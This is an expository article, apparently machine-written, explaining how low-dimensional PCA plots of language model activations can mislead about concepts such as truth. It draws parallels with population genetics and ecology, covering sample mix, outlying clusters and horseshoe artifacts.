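# When low-dimensional projections of language model activations mislead about concepts

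## Activations, projections and what it means to call a concept an axis

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. One list can hold several thousand numbers, too many for anyone to inspect, so researchers who want to know what the lists represent often reduce each one to two or three numbers and plot the result. Sometimes true statements gather on one side of the plot and false ones on the other, or sentences shade from gloomy to cheerful across it. Researchers usually conclude that the model represents truth, or sentiment, along an axis. Such plots can mislead, in ways that geneticists and ecologists discovered long before language models existed.

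Menozzi, Piazza and Cavalli-Sforza (1978), in *Synthetic maps of human gene frequencies in Europeans*, condensed the frequencies of 38 gene variants into a few summary numbers for each place in Europe and the Near East, then shaded a map by each summary. The leading summary held close to 30% of the information and changed gradually across the continent. They interpreted the gradient as the trace of early farmers who migrated into Europe and brought agriculture with them. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave simple statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", to models of Meta's LLaMA-2 family and similarly computed two summary numbers for each statement. In a scatter plot of these numbers, the true statements separated from the false ones.

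Both pictures come from principal component analysis (PCA), and the map has been criticized for longer. Novembre and Stephens, in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that gradients and waves like those on the maps generally arise when genetic similarity declines with distance, even without a particular migration. Ancient DNA has since confirmed that farmers did move into Europe from the Near East, but the maps were poor evidence for it. The argument doesn't depend on the data being genetic, so it also applies when people use PCA on language models. Unlike geneticists, who can't rerun the settlement of Europe, these researchers can run new prompts or change a model's internal values and observe the effect.

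### Where the numbers come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a starting list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as

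h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The residual stream is the running total to which every module adds its output. An activation, written h(ℓ), is the list of numbers that the model computes at layer ℓ for one token. In LLaMA-2-13B, this list has 5,120 entries, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in 5,120-dimensional space.

Any plot of activations therefore depends on a layer and a token chosen before any statistical analysis. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark used activations from layer 15 at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. When they used the last word instead, the statements sometimes grouped mainly by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

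A concept axis is a direction in this space along which a concept supposedly varies. Projecting an activation x onto a direction w of length one means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products: w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The result is a single number that gives the point's position along that direction and discards all other information about the point. In theory, no individual entry of the residual stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space without changing the computation, and a concept could lie along any direction. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some entries are special in practice, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. In a plot, a few coordinates that vary unusually widely can dominate a leading component.

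### Principal component analysis, step by step

Put n activations into a table X with one row per prompt and d columns.

1. Centre the table: subtract from each column its average. The origin of the plot is now the average of whatever prompts went in.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n, a d-by-d table that records how each pair of columns varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. The number λ is the variance of the sample along v. Sort them by λ. The direction with the largest is the first principal component (PC1). PC2 has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to PC1, and so on down.
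4. Project: the coordinate of prompt i on component k is xᵢ·vₖ.

The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a plot and its mirror image are the same result. The explained variance of component k is its share of the total:

λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

where the sum runs over all the components. The denominator is the total variance of this particular sample. A concept can go from a small share to a large one without any change in the model.

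Suppose, in a made-up example with two coordinates, that a model places a true statement about cities at (3, 1), a false one about cities at (3, −1), a true one about numbers at (−3, 1) and a false one about numbers at (−3, −1). The variance is 9 along the first coordinate, topic, and 1 along the second, truth, so PC1 is topic, with 90% of the variance, and PC2 is truth, with 10%. If we delete the two statements about numbers and re-centre the data, the remaining points are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and PC1 is now truth, with 100% of the variance.

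Marks and Tegmark say they built their curated datasets to vary little in anything except truth, so the datasets resemble the reduced list. For statements of the form "x is larger than y", they used only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, because when they included smaller numbers, the leading components mostly tracked the sizes of the numbers. This is a reasonable way to look for truth, but it means that truth is prominent in the plot partly because of how they chose the data.

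There is another route to the same coordinates, and it makes the dependence on the sample plainer. Geneticists often have a few hundred people and several hundred thousand genetic markers, which makes C enormous. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, explains the shortcut: work with the n-by-n table K = XXᵀ / n, whose entries measure how similar each pair of samples is. Suppose u is an eigenvector of K with length one, so that Ku = λu. Multiply both sides by Xᵀ and the equation becomes C(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu). So Xᵀu is an eigenvector of C with the same λ, and once it has been scaled to length one, the coordinates of the samples along it are

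√(nλ) · u

In the four-statement case, the product of the true city statement with itself is 10. Its product is 8 with the false city statement, −8 with the true number statement and −10 with the false number statement. The leading eigenvector of the full table is (½, ½, −½, −½), and multiplying it by √(4 × 9) = 6 gives the PC1 coordinates 3, 3, −3, −3.

So the picture depends only on the similarities among the samples present. Adding one prompt gives K another row and column, and the centring changes all the existing entries too. McVean also shows that in the simplest case, with two internally uniform populations, the share of variance explained by PC1 equals Fst, the geneticists' measure of how much of the variation lies between groups.

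### Directions chosen with labels

PCA does not use labels. A researcher colours the points by truth value afterwards and checks whether the colours separate. Two common methods find a direction for a known concept more directly, by using the labels from the start.

The difference-of-means direction, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, runs from the average activation of one class to the average of the other. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict the label from the activation. It is usually a logistic regression, which outputs the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training fits w and b to the labels. In the four-statement case, both methods return the truth coordinate, even though PC1 is topic. Both also return a direction for any labelling, even one assigned by coin flips.

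These methods can give different directions. Suppose eight statements occupy the same four positions, but three of the four true ones are about cities and three of the four false ones are about numbers. The class averages are (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1), so the difference of means is (3, 2), which points more towards topic than truth. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights recovers the truth coordinate, because it converges on the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

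Marks and Tegmark describe the opposite case, in which the difference of means finds the truth direction and the probe does not. Suppose truth lies along (0, 1) and another feature lies along (1, 1), and that this other feature varies widely but equally among true and false statements. The difference of means recovers (0, 1) exactly. The probe learns (−1, 1) because that direction cancels the other feature entirely, so it classifies very well even though its direction is 45 degrees away from truth. They also prove that when the classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance Σ, logistic regression finds Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the difference of means, and that this points the same way as θ only in special cases. Neither method is safer in general, since the difference of means is vulnerable to an unbalanced mix of prompt topics, formats and classes, and the probe is vulnerable to overlapping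 features.

### Five claims that one plot has to carry

The idea behind talk of axes is the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues put it, a concept corresponds to a direction such that the projection onto it roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour to match. The strong version extends this to all concepts, the weak version only to some. The survey finds support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. Even for a single concept, though, saying that the model has an axis for it can mean at least five things:

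1. *Separation*: a flat boundary in activation space divides the classes.
2. *Dominance*: the concept accounts for more of the variance than anything else does.
3. *Straightness*: the concept takes up one dimension, and degrees of it fall along a straight line.
4. *Transfer*: the same direction works on held-out data, with other topics and other sentence forms.
5. *Use*: the model's own computation depends on where an activation lies along the direction.

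A tidy scatter plot tends to suggest all five at once. The four-statement case has separation without dominance, since truth divides the points perfectly but accounts for only a tenth of the variance. Transfer can fail even when each dataset separates well on its own. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets, so the direction marking truth in one marked falsehood in the other.

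A two-class plot is least able to test whether a concept lies along a straight line, because two averages always do. Marks and Tegmark cite a concept-erasure theorem which implies that, after collapsing the activations along the difference-of-means direction, no linear classifier can recover anything about a two-valued label. This holds for every two-valued label, however complex its representation, so a probe's failure after this operation is not evidence that the concept was one-dimensional. Testing that requires a graded concept or more than two classes.

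Showing that a model uses a direction requires an intervention, because use is a causal claim. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along several candidate directions and measured how far the model's verdicts moved between "false" and "true". Directions that classified about equally well sometimes differed severalfold in their effect on the verdicts. A model could plausibly come to use such a direction because distinguishing true statements from false ones helps predict what comes next when each kind tends to appear with its own. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text with this pattern, and it learned to separate the two linearly. Even a successful intervention does not show that a direction is the only structure involved. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a model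 more or less likely to refuse requests. It may be one of several structures that affect refusal, with the others still unidentified.

### Artifacts and misreadings

A sampling artifact is a pattern that changes with the samples while the thing under study stays the same. The topic axis that vanished with the two number statements fits this definition. Choosing prompts carefully is fine, since every controlled experiment involves similar choices. But it is a mistake to attribute a feature of the prompt list to the model, for example by citing high explained variance as evidence of how important the concept is in the model.

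A projection artifact comes from the method or from the dimensions that the projection discards, and it will reappear in fresh samples of the same kind. The procedure behind the genetic maps interpolates between sampled places before it extracts components, and *A Problem with Synthetic Maps* (Sokal, Oden and Thomson, 1999) showed that this can produce apparent geographic trends from spatially random data. Discarding dimensions can make different things look alike. McVean notes that on an axis fitted to two populations, people of mixed descent fall in between, but members of a third population with no mixed descent can fall there too. The plot leaves out the directions that distinguish the third population. The question "Where is Paris?" is neither true nor false, yet it has a coordinate on any truth axis, and if that coordinate is near the middle, the question will look like a half-truth.

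The remaining kind of error is to misread a correct pattern. In *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture*, François, Currat and colleagues simulated farmers who spread across Europe from the southeast and completely replaced the people already there. In 19 of 20 runs the PC1 gradient ran from southwest to northeast, at right angles to the migration, so anyone who took the gradient for the farmers' route would have been wrong. Sampling every cell of a regular grid gave the same result for most settings.

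More data of the same kind does not correct a misreading. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements, all simple and uncontroversial, cannot distinguish truth from closely related concepts such as "commonly believed". Ten thousand more statements about cities would define the two clusters more clearly, but would not show which of these concepts separates them. That would require true statements that most people think are false.

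## How the mix of samples sets the principal components

Deleting half of the dataset changed its first component in the four-statement case, but a milder change is often enough. Two datasets with the same kinds of prompts in different proportions can have different first components. McVean worked out how this happens with two populations, and the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to genes.

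### Two groups in unequal numbers

Suppose that a fraction p of the samples comes from group A and the rest from group B. The group averages are a distance D apart, and we ignore variation inside the groups. Put A at 0 and B at D. The average of the whole sample is then (1 − p)D, and PCA subtracts it, which leaves

A at −(1 − p)D and B at pD

The groups are still D apart, whatever their proportions, but the origin has moved towards the larger group. McVean simulated 80 genomes from one population and 20 from another. With enough genetic markers to distinguish the split from noise, the larger group lay 0.2D from the origin and the smaller one 0.8D away on the other side. So a group may be far from the origin of a plot just because it has few members.

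To get the variance along this direction, weight each squared coordinate by the group's share of the sample:

p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D²

If the means of two groups are a distance D apart, the difference between them contributes a variance of 0.25D² when the sample is split evenly, which is the maximum. This falls to 0.16D² with an 80/20 split and to less than 0.05D² with a 95/5 split, so the same difference produces about five times as much variance in an even sample as in a 95/5 one. Since PCA ranks directions by variance, the proportions help determine which difference between samples becomes PC1.

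With more groups, the proportions can also change the shape of the projection. McVean considered nine populations on a lattice, each exchanging migrants with its immediate neighbours. The first two components reproduced the lattice when he sampled all nine equally, but distorted it when he sampled them unequally, even though the migration rates were the same. The distortion appeared in the exact solution as well as in simulations with 180 samples and 10,000 markers, so it wasn't due to noise.

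Uneven sampling can distort the projection because the populations don't lie in a plane. Chance changes in gene frequencies move each population partly in a direction of its own, and two components can't show all of these directions. Taking more samples from some populations increases the variance along the directions that set them apart, and these can then displace the lattice directions. McVean recommended discarding samples until the populations are more equally represented, and called this "the only way to avoid this problem". He also noted that multidimensional scaling, a related method that starts from a table of distances, seems to behave much like PCA.

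### Elhaik's colours

In *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, Elhaik (2022) took the criticism much further, starting with a toy model with an obvious right answer. Each "population" is a colour, represented by its amounts of red, green and blue. Red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and black is (0, 0, 0), so black is equally far from the other three. Elhaik then added a little random noise to each sample.

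With equal numbers of each colour, the first two components hold 88% of the variance, and black lies in the middle of a triangle formed by the other colours. Elhaik then imagines rival research groups arguing over the origin of black. Each group collects a new set of samples and finds black closest to a different colour. The table gives some of his sample sizes and the distances from black to the other colours in the two-component projection, calculated from the colour values without noise. In the full three dimensions, each of these distances is 1.

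| Red | Green | Blue | Black | Black to red on the plot | Black to green | Black to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

In each of the uneven cases, black is closest to whichever of the three other colours is rarest. Black and blue, for example, differ only in their amount of blue. If few samples contain any blue, there is little variance in that direction, so it becomes the third component. The plot omits that component, so black and blue appear close together.

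The GitHub user dshriner, in *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, reworked the model in new code that separates two steps of PCA, rotating the data and dropping components. The rotation makes the coordinates uncorrelated and changes no distances, so with all three components black is still exactly 1 away from each of the other colours. The distortion comes entirely from dropping the third component. Some of Elhaik's captions describe distances such as 0.82 as calculated over all three components, but that is the distance over two. The two-dimensional plots are still distorted, and a two-dimensional plot of 5,120-dimensional activations drops 5,118 dimensions.

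### The same trick with people

Elhaik repeated the exercise with human genomes. Plots of world populations usually show Africans, Europeans and East Asians at the corners of a triangle, and geneticists have linked this shape to the migration out of Africa. In a plot of 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, the East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three groups. With 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians, and the other numbers unchanged, the Europeans seemed intermediate, on a line between Africans and East Asians.

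In another test, he kept 135 Han Chinese, 133 Japanese and 115 Italians and varied only the number of Mexicans. The share of Chinese and Japanese clusters that were homogeneous was 100% with 5 Mexicans, 93% with 25 and 40% with 50. Between 5 and 25, a component that separated Eurasia from America moved from third to second. The larger drop came between 25 and 50, when the meaning of the components stayed the same, so checking what each axis stood for would not have revealed it.

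Elhaik replicated a well-known plot of Indian populations, in which the first two components explained less than 8% of the variance. By changing only the non-Indian samples, he made Indians look European, East Asian or African. Four of his five alternative plots explained more variance than the original, between 8% and 14%, so explained variance could not be used to decide which plot to believe.

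He concluded that PCA is unsuitable for population genetics, that almost all its results are wrong, and that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. He recommended ancestry methods that he had helped develop.

He also rejected McVean's remedy of equal sampling, arguing that it works only in well-controlled simulations where the populations are arranged symmetrically, as on the lattice. He added that the study McVean gave as an example of equal representation had between 1 and 219 people per population. But the two plots he cites against equal sampling don't test it, because both use unequal samples. One has 200 samples of black and 10 of each other colour.

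A different experiment supports him better. He started with 16 populations, left out a different one each time, and drew ten random people from each of the other 15. Puerto Ricans appeared close to Europeans in one plot and between Africans and Europeans in another. Some of this shift may come from drawing different people each time, but it can't come from unequal sample sizes. McVean's advice to sample populations equally assumes that we already know which populations to include.

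Taleb, Zalloua and colleagues (2023), in *Informational Rescaling of PCA Maps with Application to Genetic Distance*, call mismatched sample sizes, cherry-picking and reliance on two dimensions "standard statistical problems" that more rigorous use of standard checks can fix. Their own objection is that distances on a PCA map don't scale with information. PCA coordinates are proportional to correlations, but a correlation of 0.7 carries more than twice as much information as one of 0.5, by the formula −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. When they rescaled a genetic PCA map of world populations to reflect information, Puerto Ricans and Colombians moved nearer to Mexicans and Peruvians. But the rescaling starts from components that PCA has already found, so it doesn't remove their dependence on the sample.

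In Technology Networks' *Flaws in Popular Genetic Method Identified*, William Amos, a Cambridge professor who took no part in the study, raises the more practical concern that anyone who runs PCA several times will be tempted to keep whichever output makes the best story.

I think it's fair to separate Elhaik's observations from his verdict.

Sample sizes do move groups around a plot, distances in two dimensions can be badly wrong, and a position between two groups isn't evidence of mixture. But PCA is more predictable than he suggests, since anyone can calculate the colour results in advance from the sample sizes. His count of suspect studies is a count of papers that used PCA plots, but a paper is suspect only if its conclusion depends on the plot and would change with a different reasonable sample.

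### Equal numbers, different boundaries

In simulations of farmers migrating into Europe, François and colleagues found that PC1 usually ran across the migration route, even with equal sampling. They had taken 20 individuals at each of 60 sites, partly because of McVean's warning about irregular samples. They attributed the result to allele surfing, in which a few founders at the front of an expansion can carry a gene variant to high frequency by chance. Different variants become common in neighbouring sectors of the front, which creates strong contrasts across the direction of travel.

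DeGiorgio and Rosenberg, in *Geographic Sampling Scheme as a Determinant of the Major Axis*, found that sampling different areas could change the direction of PC1 even when the simulated population history was the same. They simulated a population that spread outwards from the centre of a grid. Each new settlement had 100 individuals for its first five generations and then grew to 500, and the outermost settlements were forty foundings away from the source. They took 20 chromosomes from every settlement in the area they sampled. PC1 ran across the overall direction of the expansion when they sampled the north-eastern quarter of the grid, but along it when they sampled a triangle extending north from the source.

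The difference depends on which contrasts the sampled area contains, because PC1 followed the larger contrast in each case. In the north-eastern quarter, the most dissimilar settlements were those at the northern and eastern tips. Their lineages had been separate since the start of the expansion, and both had lost diversity at every founding. Fst between them was 0.629, compared with 0.261 between the source and the middle of the frontier. The triangle didn't include the eastern tip. Its largest Fst, 0.410, was between the source and a settlement due north of it, while Fst between its two side corners was only 0.220.

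The northern result also held for a square area and for low or moderate migration between neighbours, but with very heavy migration PC1 ran across the expansion instead. So a gradient on a map could come from an expansion along it, an expansion across it or, as Novembre and Stephens showed, no expansion at all. Every settlement contributed equally to these samples, so balancing the numbers further would not have helped.

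### A small cluster far away

The two-group formula also implies that a small group can determine PC1 if it is far enough from the other samples. Suppose the leading direction in a dataset has standard deviation s, and we add a cluster displaced by a distance D at right angles to it. If the cluster makes up a fraction p of the sample, the direction of displacement becomes PC1 once p(1 − p)D² exceeds s². This requires a distance of about 2.8s for a cluster that makes up 15% of the sample, and about 4.6s for one that makes up 5%. A few prompts of computer code could plausibly be that far from a set of English sentences.

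*Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (Li, Li and Yao, 2026) examines how a shifted cluster of samples contaminates PCA in high dimensions. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, a cluster with 15% of the points turned PC1 almost perpendicular to the first component of the clean data. In the high-dimensional tests, an established "robust PCA" method failed even when the cluster held only 5% of the samples. That method is designed for errors in a few scattered entries, whereas a shifted cluster can differ from the other samples in every coordinate. The researchers placed smaller clusters farther from the other samples, so a 5% cluster closer to them might not have the same effect.

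They also prove that, under their assumptions, the original components survive the contamination and mainly change rank, so the original PC1 might become PC2 or PC3. To identify which components come from a shifted cluster, they add an artificial shift to some or all of the samples and run PCA again. The variance of components that reflect differences between group averages changes, while components that reflect variation within groups stay nearly the same. In 200 trials with 900 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the method recovered the original first component with an alignment above 95%, while the alternatives did little better than a random direction.

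There are two obstacles to using this procedure on language models. First, the proof assumes that clusters shift in random directions unrelated to the rest of the data, which may not be true of code or of text in another language. Second, a truth axis is itself a difference between two group averages, so the procedure could discard it along with the contamination, having no way to distinguish the clusters the researcher cares about from the others. Li and colleagues note that other work usually treats the shifts as the signal and the remaining variation as the noise.

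### From populations to prompts

Suppose a model's activations separate statements about two topics by 6 units, and separate true from false statements by 4 units in a perpendicular direction. If half of the statements in each topic are true, the variance due to truth is ¼ × 4² = 4. The variance due to topic is p(1 − p) × 6², where p is the larger topic's share of the statements.

| Topic mix | Topic variance | Truth variance | PC1 | Variance explained by PC1 |
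|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 9 | 4 | topic | 69% |
| 80/20 | 5.76 | 4 | topic | 59% |
| 95/5 | 1.71 | 4 | truth | 70% |

PC1 switches from topic to truth when the larger topic makes up about 87% of the prompts. Depending on their mix of prompts, two researchers who correctly analyze the same model could report either that topic dominates its activations, with 69% of the variance, or that truth does, with 70%. In the 95/5 sample, the rarer topic is still 6 units away from the common one, but it appears as a small group of outliers on PC2, which someone cleaning up the plot might remove.

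Truth and topic are independent in this example. If they are correlated, PC1 can be a blend of the two. The dataset could instead have equal numbers of statements about each topic and equal numbers of true and false statements overall, but with 80% of the statements about one topic true and 80% of those about the other false. The covariance between the two coordinates would then be 3.6, and PC1 would tilt about 28 degrees from topic towards truth. Colouring the points by truth value would show a visible gradient along PC1, most of which is due to topic. Checking the overall totals would not reveal this correlation, because they are balanced.

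### Choosing and reporting a mix

It therefore makes sense to balance combinations of features. A study of truth would use similar numbers of true and false statements within each topic, sentence form, length and final word, as far as the language allows. It would also balance negation, since leaving out negated statements is itself a choice of mix. If some combinations are scarce, a researcher can weight the prompts in the covariance matrix so that every combination counts equally, instead of discarding data.

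Another option is to subtract each topic's average activation from the activations of its prompts before running PCA. In the example, this removes the topic variance and makes truth PC1 for any topic mix. It can't help if all the statements about one topic are true and all those about the other are false, because subtracting the topic averages then also removes the difference between true and false statements.

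A researcher can also fit the components to a balanced set and then project the remaining prompts onto them, so that the extra prompts don't affect the axes. McVean recommends something similar for people of mixed ancestry. But the balanced set has to include every kind of prompt that matters. When Elhaik projected Japanese samples onto components fitted only to Africans and Europeans, the samples looked like a mixture of the two.

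Whether a dataset is balanced depends on how we divide its prompts into groups. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of statements about cities, rivers, mountains and arithmetic, and the model places the three geographical topics close together. The dataset is balanced across the four topics, but three quarters of it is geography. With the separations used above, the variance between geography and arithmetic is 6.75, whereas an even split would give 9. Neither figure is correct, because the model has no built-in list of topics.

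Balancing the samples also does not guarantee that the concept of interest will be PC1. In the evenly balanced example, PC1 was topic, even though an even split between true and false statements gives truth the largest variance it can have. If only 10% of the statements were false, the variance due to truth would be 1.44 instead of 4.

Researchers who publish a PCA plot should report the number of prompts in each combination of concept, topic and format, including any they removed as outliers. Alongside the explained variance, they should report the distance between the class averages and the spread within each class. If the topics and formats within each class stay the same, that distance doesn't depend on how many prompts each class has, so readers can use it to work out what another class ratio would have produced. Repeating the plot with a second plausible mix or with resampled prompts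 also helps. Because of the temptation Amos describes, researchers should also report how many mixes they tried before choosing the one in the figure.

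## Why ordered samples produce waves and arches

Balancing the groups in a sample doesn't help when the samples form an order instead of groups, such as villages along a coast, soils ranging from acid to alkaline, or sentences written to range from gloomy to cheerful. Neighbours in the order resemble each other and the resemblance fades with distance, so PCA tends to produce waves. PC1 rises from one end of the order to the other, PC2 separates the middle from both ends, and later components go up and down more often. If we plot PC2 against PC1, the samples form an arch, which looks like evidence of two variables even when there is only one.

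### Gradients without migrations

Menozzi and colleagues linked the gradient on their map of Europe to early farmers. Cavalli-Sforza then published similar maps for other continents, including maps of the lower components, and interpreted their gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations.

Novembre and Stephens simulated a 31 by 31 grid of populations that exchanged migrants at a constant, uniform rate, to see what such maps look like without any specific migration event. They sampled a 15 by 15 block of the grid at 500 genetic markers, computed the principal components and repeated the simulation ten times. PC1 was always a gradient across the block, and PC2 was a gradient at right angles to it. PC3 was usually shaped like a saddle and PC4 like a mound or a bowl. A mound on a map of genes looks very much like a homeland from which people spread, although the simulations included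 no such expansion.

The angle of the PC1 gradient varied from run to run, but less than one might expect. Four of the ten runs had a gradient from north-west to south-east, and about 10 of the 45 pairs of runs had roughly the same PC1 and PC2. The runs had independent histories, so two datasets can produce matching maps without a shared event causing them. The same caution applies when two language models produce similar plots from the same ordered list of prompts.

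Novembre and Stephens also examined real data from greenish warblers, which live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The populations that meet at the northern end don't interbreed, so the ring is effectively a bent line. The data covered 62 genetic markers in 105 birds from 26 sites, but they left out five sites outside the central ring. PC1 followed a bird's position along the ring and PC2 followed its distance from the middle, which gave a horseshoe. PC3 had no clear relation to geography. In small datasets, noise usually hides the later waves.

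### Where the waves come from

Suppose that the similarity between two samples depends only on how many steps apart they are, and write c(k) for the similarity at k steps. The table of similarities then has the same value all the way along each diagonal. Mathematicians call this a Toeplitz matrix. If the line of samples had no ends, we could multiply this table by a wave, cos(ωj), where j is a sample's position and ω sets how fast the wave oscillates. The entry at position j would be

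c(0)·cos(ωj) + c(1)·[cos(ω(j+1)) + cos(ω(j−1))] + c(2)·[cos(ω(j+2)) + cos(ω(j−2))] + …

Each bracket equals 2cos(ωk)·cos(ωj), so we can take cos(ωj) outside the whole sum:

[c(0) + 2c(1)cos(ω) + 2c(2)cos(2ω) + …]·cos(ωj)

The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the table, and its eigenvalue is the sum in square brackets. When similarity declines smoothly with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because they give similar values to similar samples. The slowest wave is a constant, which centring removes.

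A real line of n samples has ends, which disturb the argument a little. The eigenvectors are then approximately the waves that fit between the ends:

component m at position j ≈ cos(mπ(j − ½)/n), for j = 1, 2, …, n

PC1 is half a wave, PC2 a full wave and PC3 one and a half waves. The derivation uses no facts about genes or migration, and the same shapes appear in time-series analysis, climatology and JPEG image compression. On a grid, the components are products of waves in the two directions, including the saddle. If the samples lie evenly around a circle, the waves come in pairs of equal frequency, and plotting the first two components against each other gives a circle.

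A single ordering of samples can produce many significant principal components. Novembre and Stephens simulated 100 populations arranged in a line, sampled 50 individuals at 1,000 genetic markers, and applied a standard significance test to the eigenvalues. Twelve of a possible 49 components were significant at the 5% level. None of the twelve was noise, but the populations differed only in their position along the line.

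### An arch from five samples

Take five samples with four yes-or-no features. Each step along the order switches on one new feature and never switches it off.

| Sample | Features | PC1 pattern | PC2 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.59 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.59 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.95 | 0.81 |

The last two columns come from the formula above with n = 5, which is exact for this table. The actual plot scales each component by its standard deviation, so PC2 is about half as tall relative to PC1 as it is in these columns. PC1 accounts for 65% of the variance and PC2 for 18%. With more samples and features of the same kind, these shares approach 61% and 15%.

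PC2 is uncorrelated with PC1, as PCA requires, but it isn't independent of it. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, the two columns satisfy

PC2 = 2·PC1² − 1

For sample 1, this is 2 × 0.95² − 1 ≈ 0.81. A sample's PC1 value determines its PC2 value, so the second column adds no information about the sample. The equation describes a parabola, which is the arch.

The arch in the PCA plot is a simplified view of a bend already present in the data. Each step from one sample to the next has length 1 and changes a different feature, so the steps are all at right angles to each other. Samples 1 and 5 are four steps apart, but by Pythagoras the straight-line distance between them is only √4 = 2. A path longer than the straight line between its ends must bend, and this one turns at every sample along the way.

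If the points lay on a straight line, there would be no arch. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* (2024), a demonstration from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, starts with 41 evenly spaced points on a line in 24 dimensions. Given only the distances between them, classical multidimensional scaling returns the straight line. If the large distances are shrunk and the small ones left nearly unchanged, the same method returns a horseshoe, which bends more as the large distances shrink further.

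### Soils and mice

Ecologists often see the arch because species replace each other along environmental gradients. A bacterium that thrives in acid soil is rare in neutral soil and absent from alkaline soil, where other species replace it. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* (Morton, Toran and colleagues, 2017) represents this turnover with a band table. Each sample contains ten species, each with a share of 1/10, and the next sample drops the species at one end of the band and adds a new one at the other.

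Two samples k steps apart differ by 1/10 in each of 2k entries, so the squared distance between them is 2k × (1/10)² = k/50, up to k = 10. After that, the samples have no species in common and the squared distance stays at 0.2. The squared distance grows linearly before it levels off, although Morton and colleagues describe the distance itself as doing so. The distance is 0.14 after one step, 0.28 after four, and 0.45 after ten or more.

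This correction changes the explanation of the arch. An arch appears if distance grows more slowly than the number of steps, even if distance never levels off however many samples we add, as in the five-sample table. Morton and colleagues instead attribute the arch to distance saturation, the levelling off after ten steps, and argue that a distance without saturation produces no horseshoe. In the band table, the path bends from the start because neighbouring steps are already at right angles. Saturation adds a further bend because, after ten steps, the samples begin to lose the species they gained earlier, which partly reverses the earlier steps.

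Their first real case used 88 soil samples from across the United States. Correspondence analysis, a relative of PCA for tables of counts, arranged the samples by acidity along a horseshoe. Distances from the most acidic sample rose steeply at pH 3 and 4 and began to level off at about pH 5. When the researchers sorted the samples by pH and the bacteria by the average pH at which they occurred, a rough diagonal band appeared. The second case followed bacteria on the skin of 120 dead mice over about eight weeks of decomposition. These samples also formed a horseshoe, ordered by time since death. Some of the bacteria that contributed to the horseshoe peaked at particular stages, two at around 15 days and another at around 30.

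They then designed a distance that doesn't saturate. It measures how far the bacteria in one sample must move along the sorted list to turn it into the other sample, so two samples with no species in common can still be close together or far apart. With this distance, the horseshoe disappeared from both datasets, and a statistic for the difference between the most acidic and most alkaline soils rose from 3.8 to 650.5. But they had sorted the list by pH, so the larger pH effect is partly a consequence of the design. The experiment supports their explanation of the horseshoe better than it supports using the new distance to discover gradients.

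### The House of Representatives

*Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) gives the fullest mathematical treatment, using 669 votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives and the 401 members who took part in at least 90% of them. The distance d between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. Because the researchers trusted small distances more than large ones, they replaced d with 1 − e^(−d), which is close to d when d is small but levels off as d grows.

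In their model, members stand at equal intervals along a line from 0 to 1. Each bill has a cut-point chosen at random on the line, and members to its left vote one way and members to its right vote the other. Two members disagree exactly when the cut-point falls between them, so their expected share of disagreements equals their distance along the line. A bill works like a feature in the five-sample table. The squared distance between two voting records is the number of disagreements, which grows linearly with the members' distance along the line. PCA on the raw votes therefore gives an arch even without the levelling-off step.

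For the levelled-off quantity, centred in the way that classical scaling centres squared distances, Diaconis and colleagues proved that the leading components of a member at position x are approximately

PC1 ≈ sin(3.67(x − ½)) and PC2 ≈ cos(6.39(x − ½))

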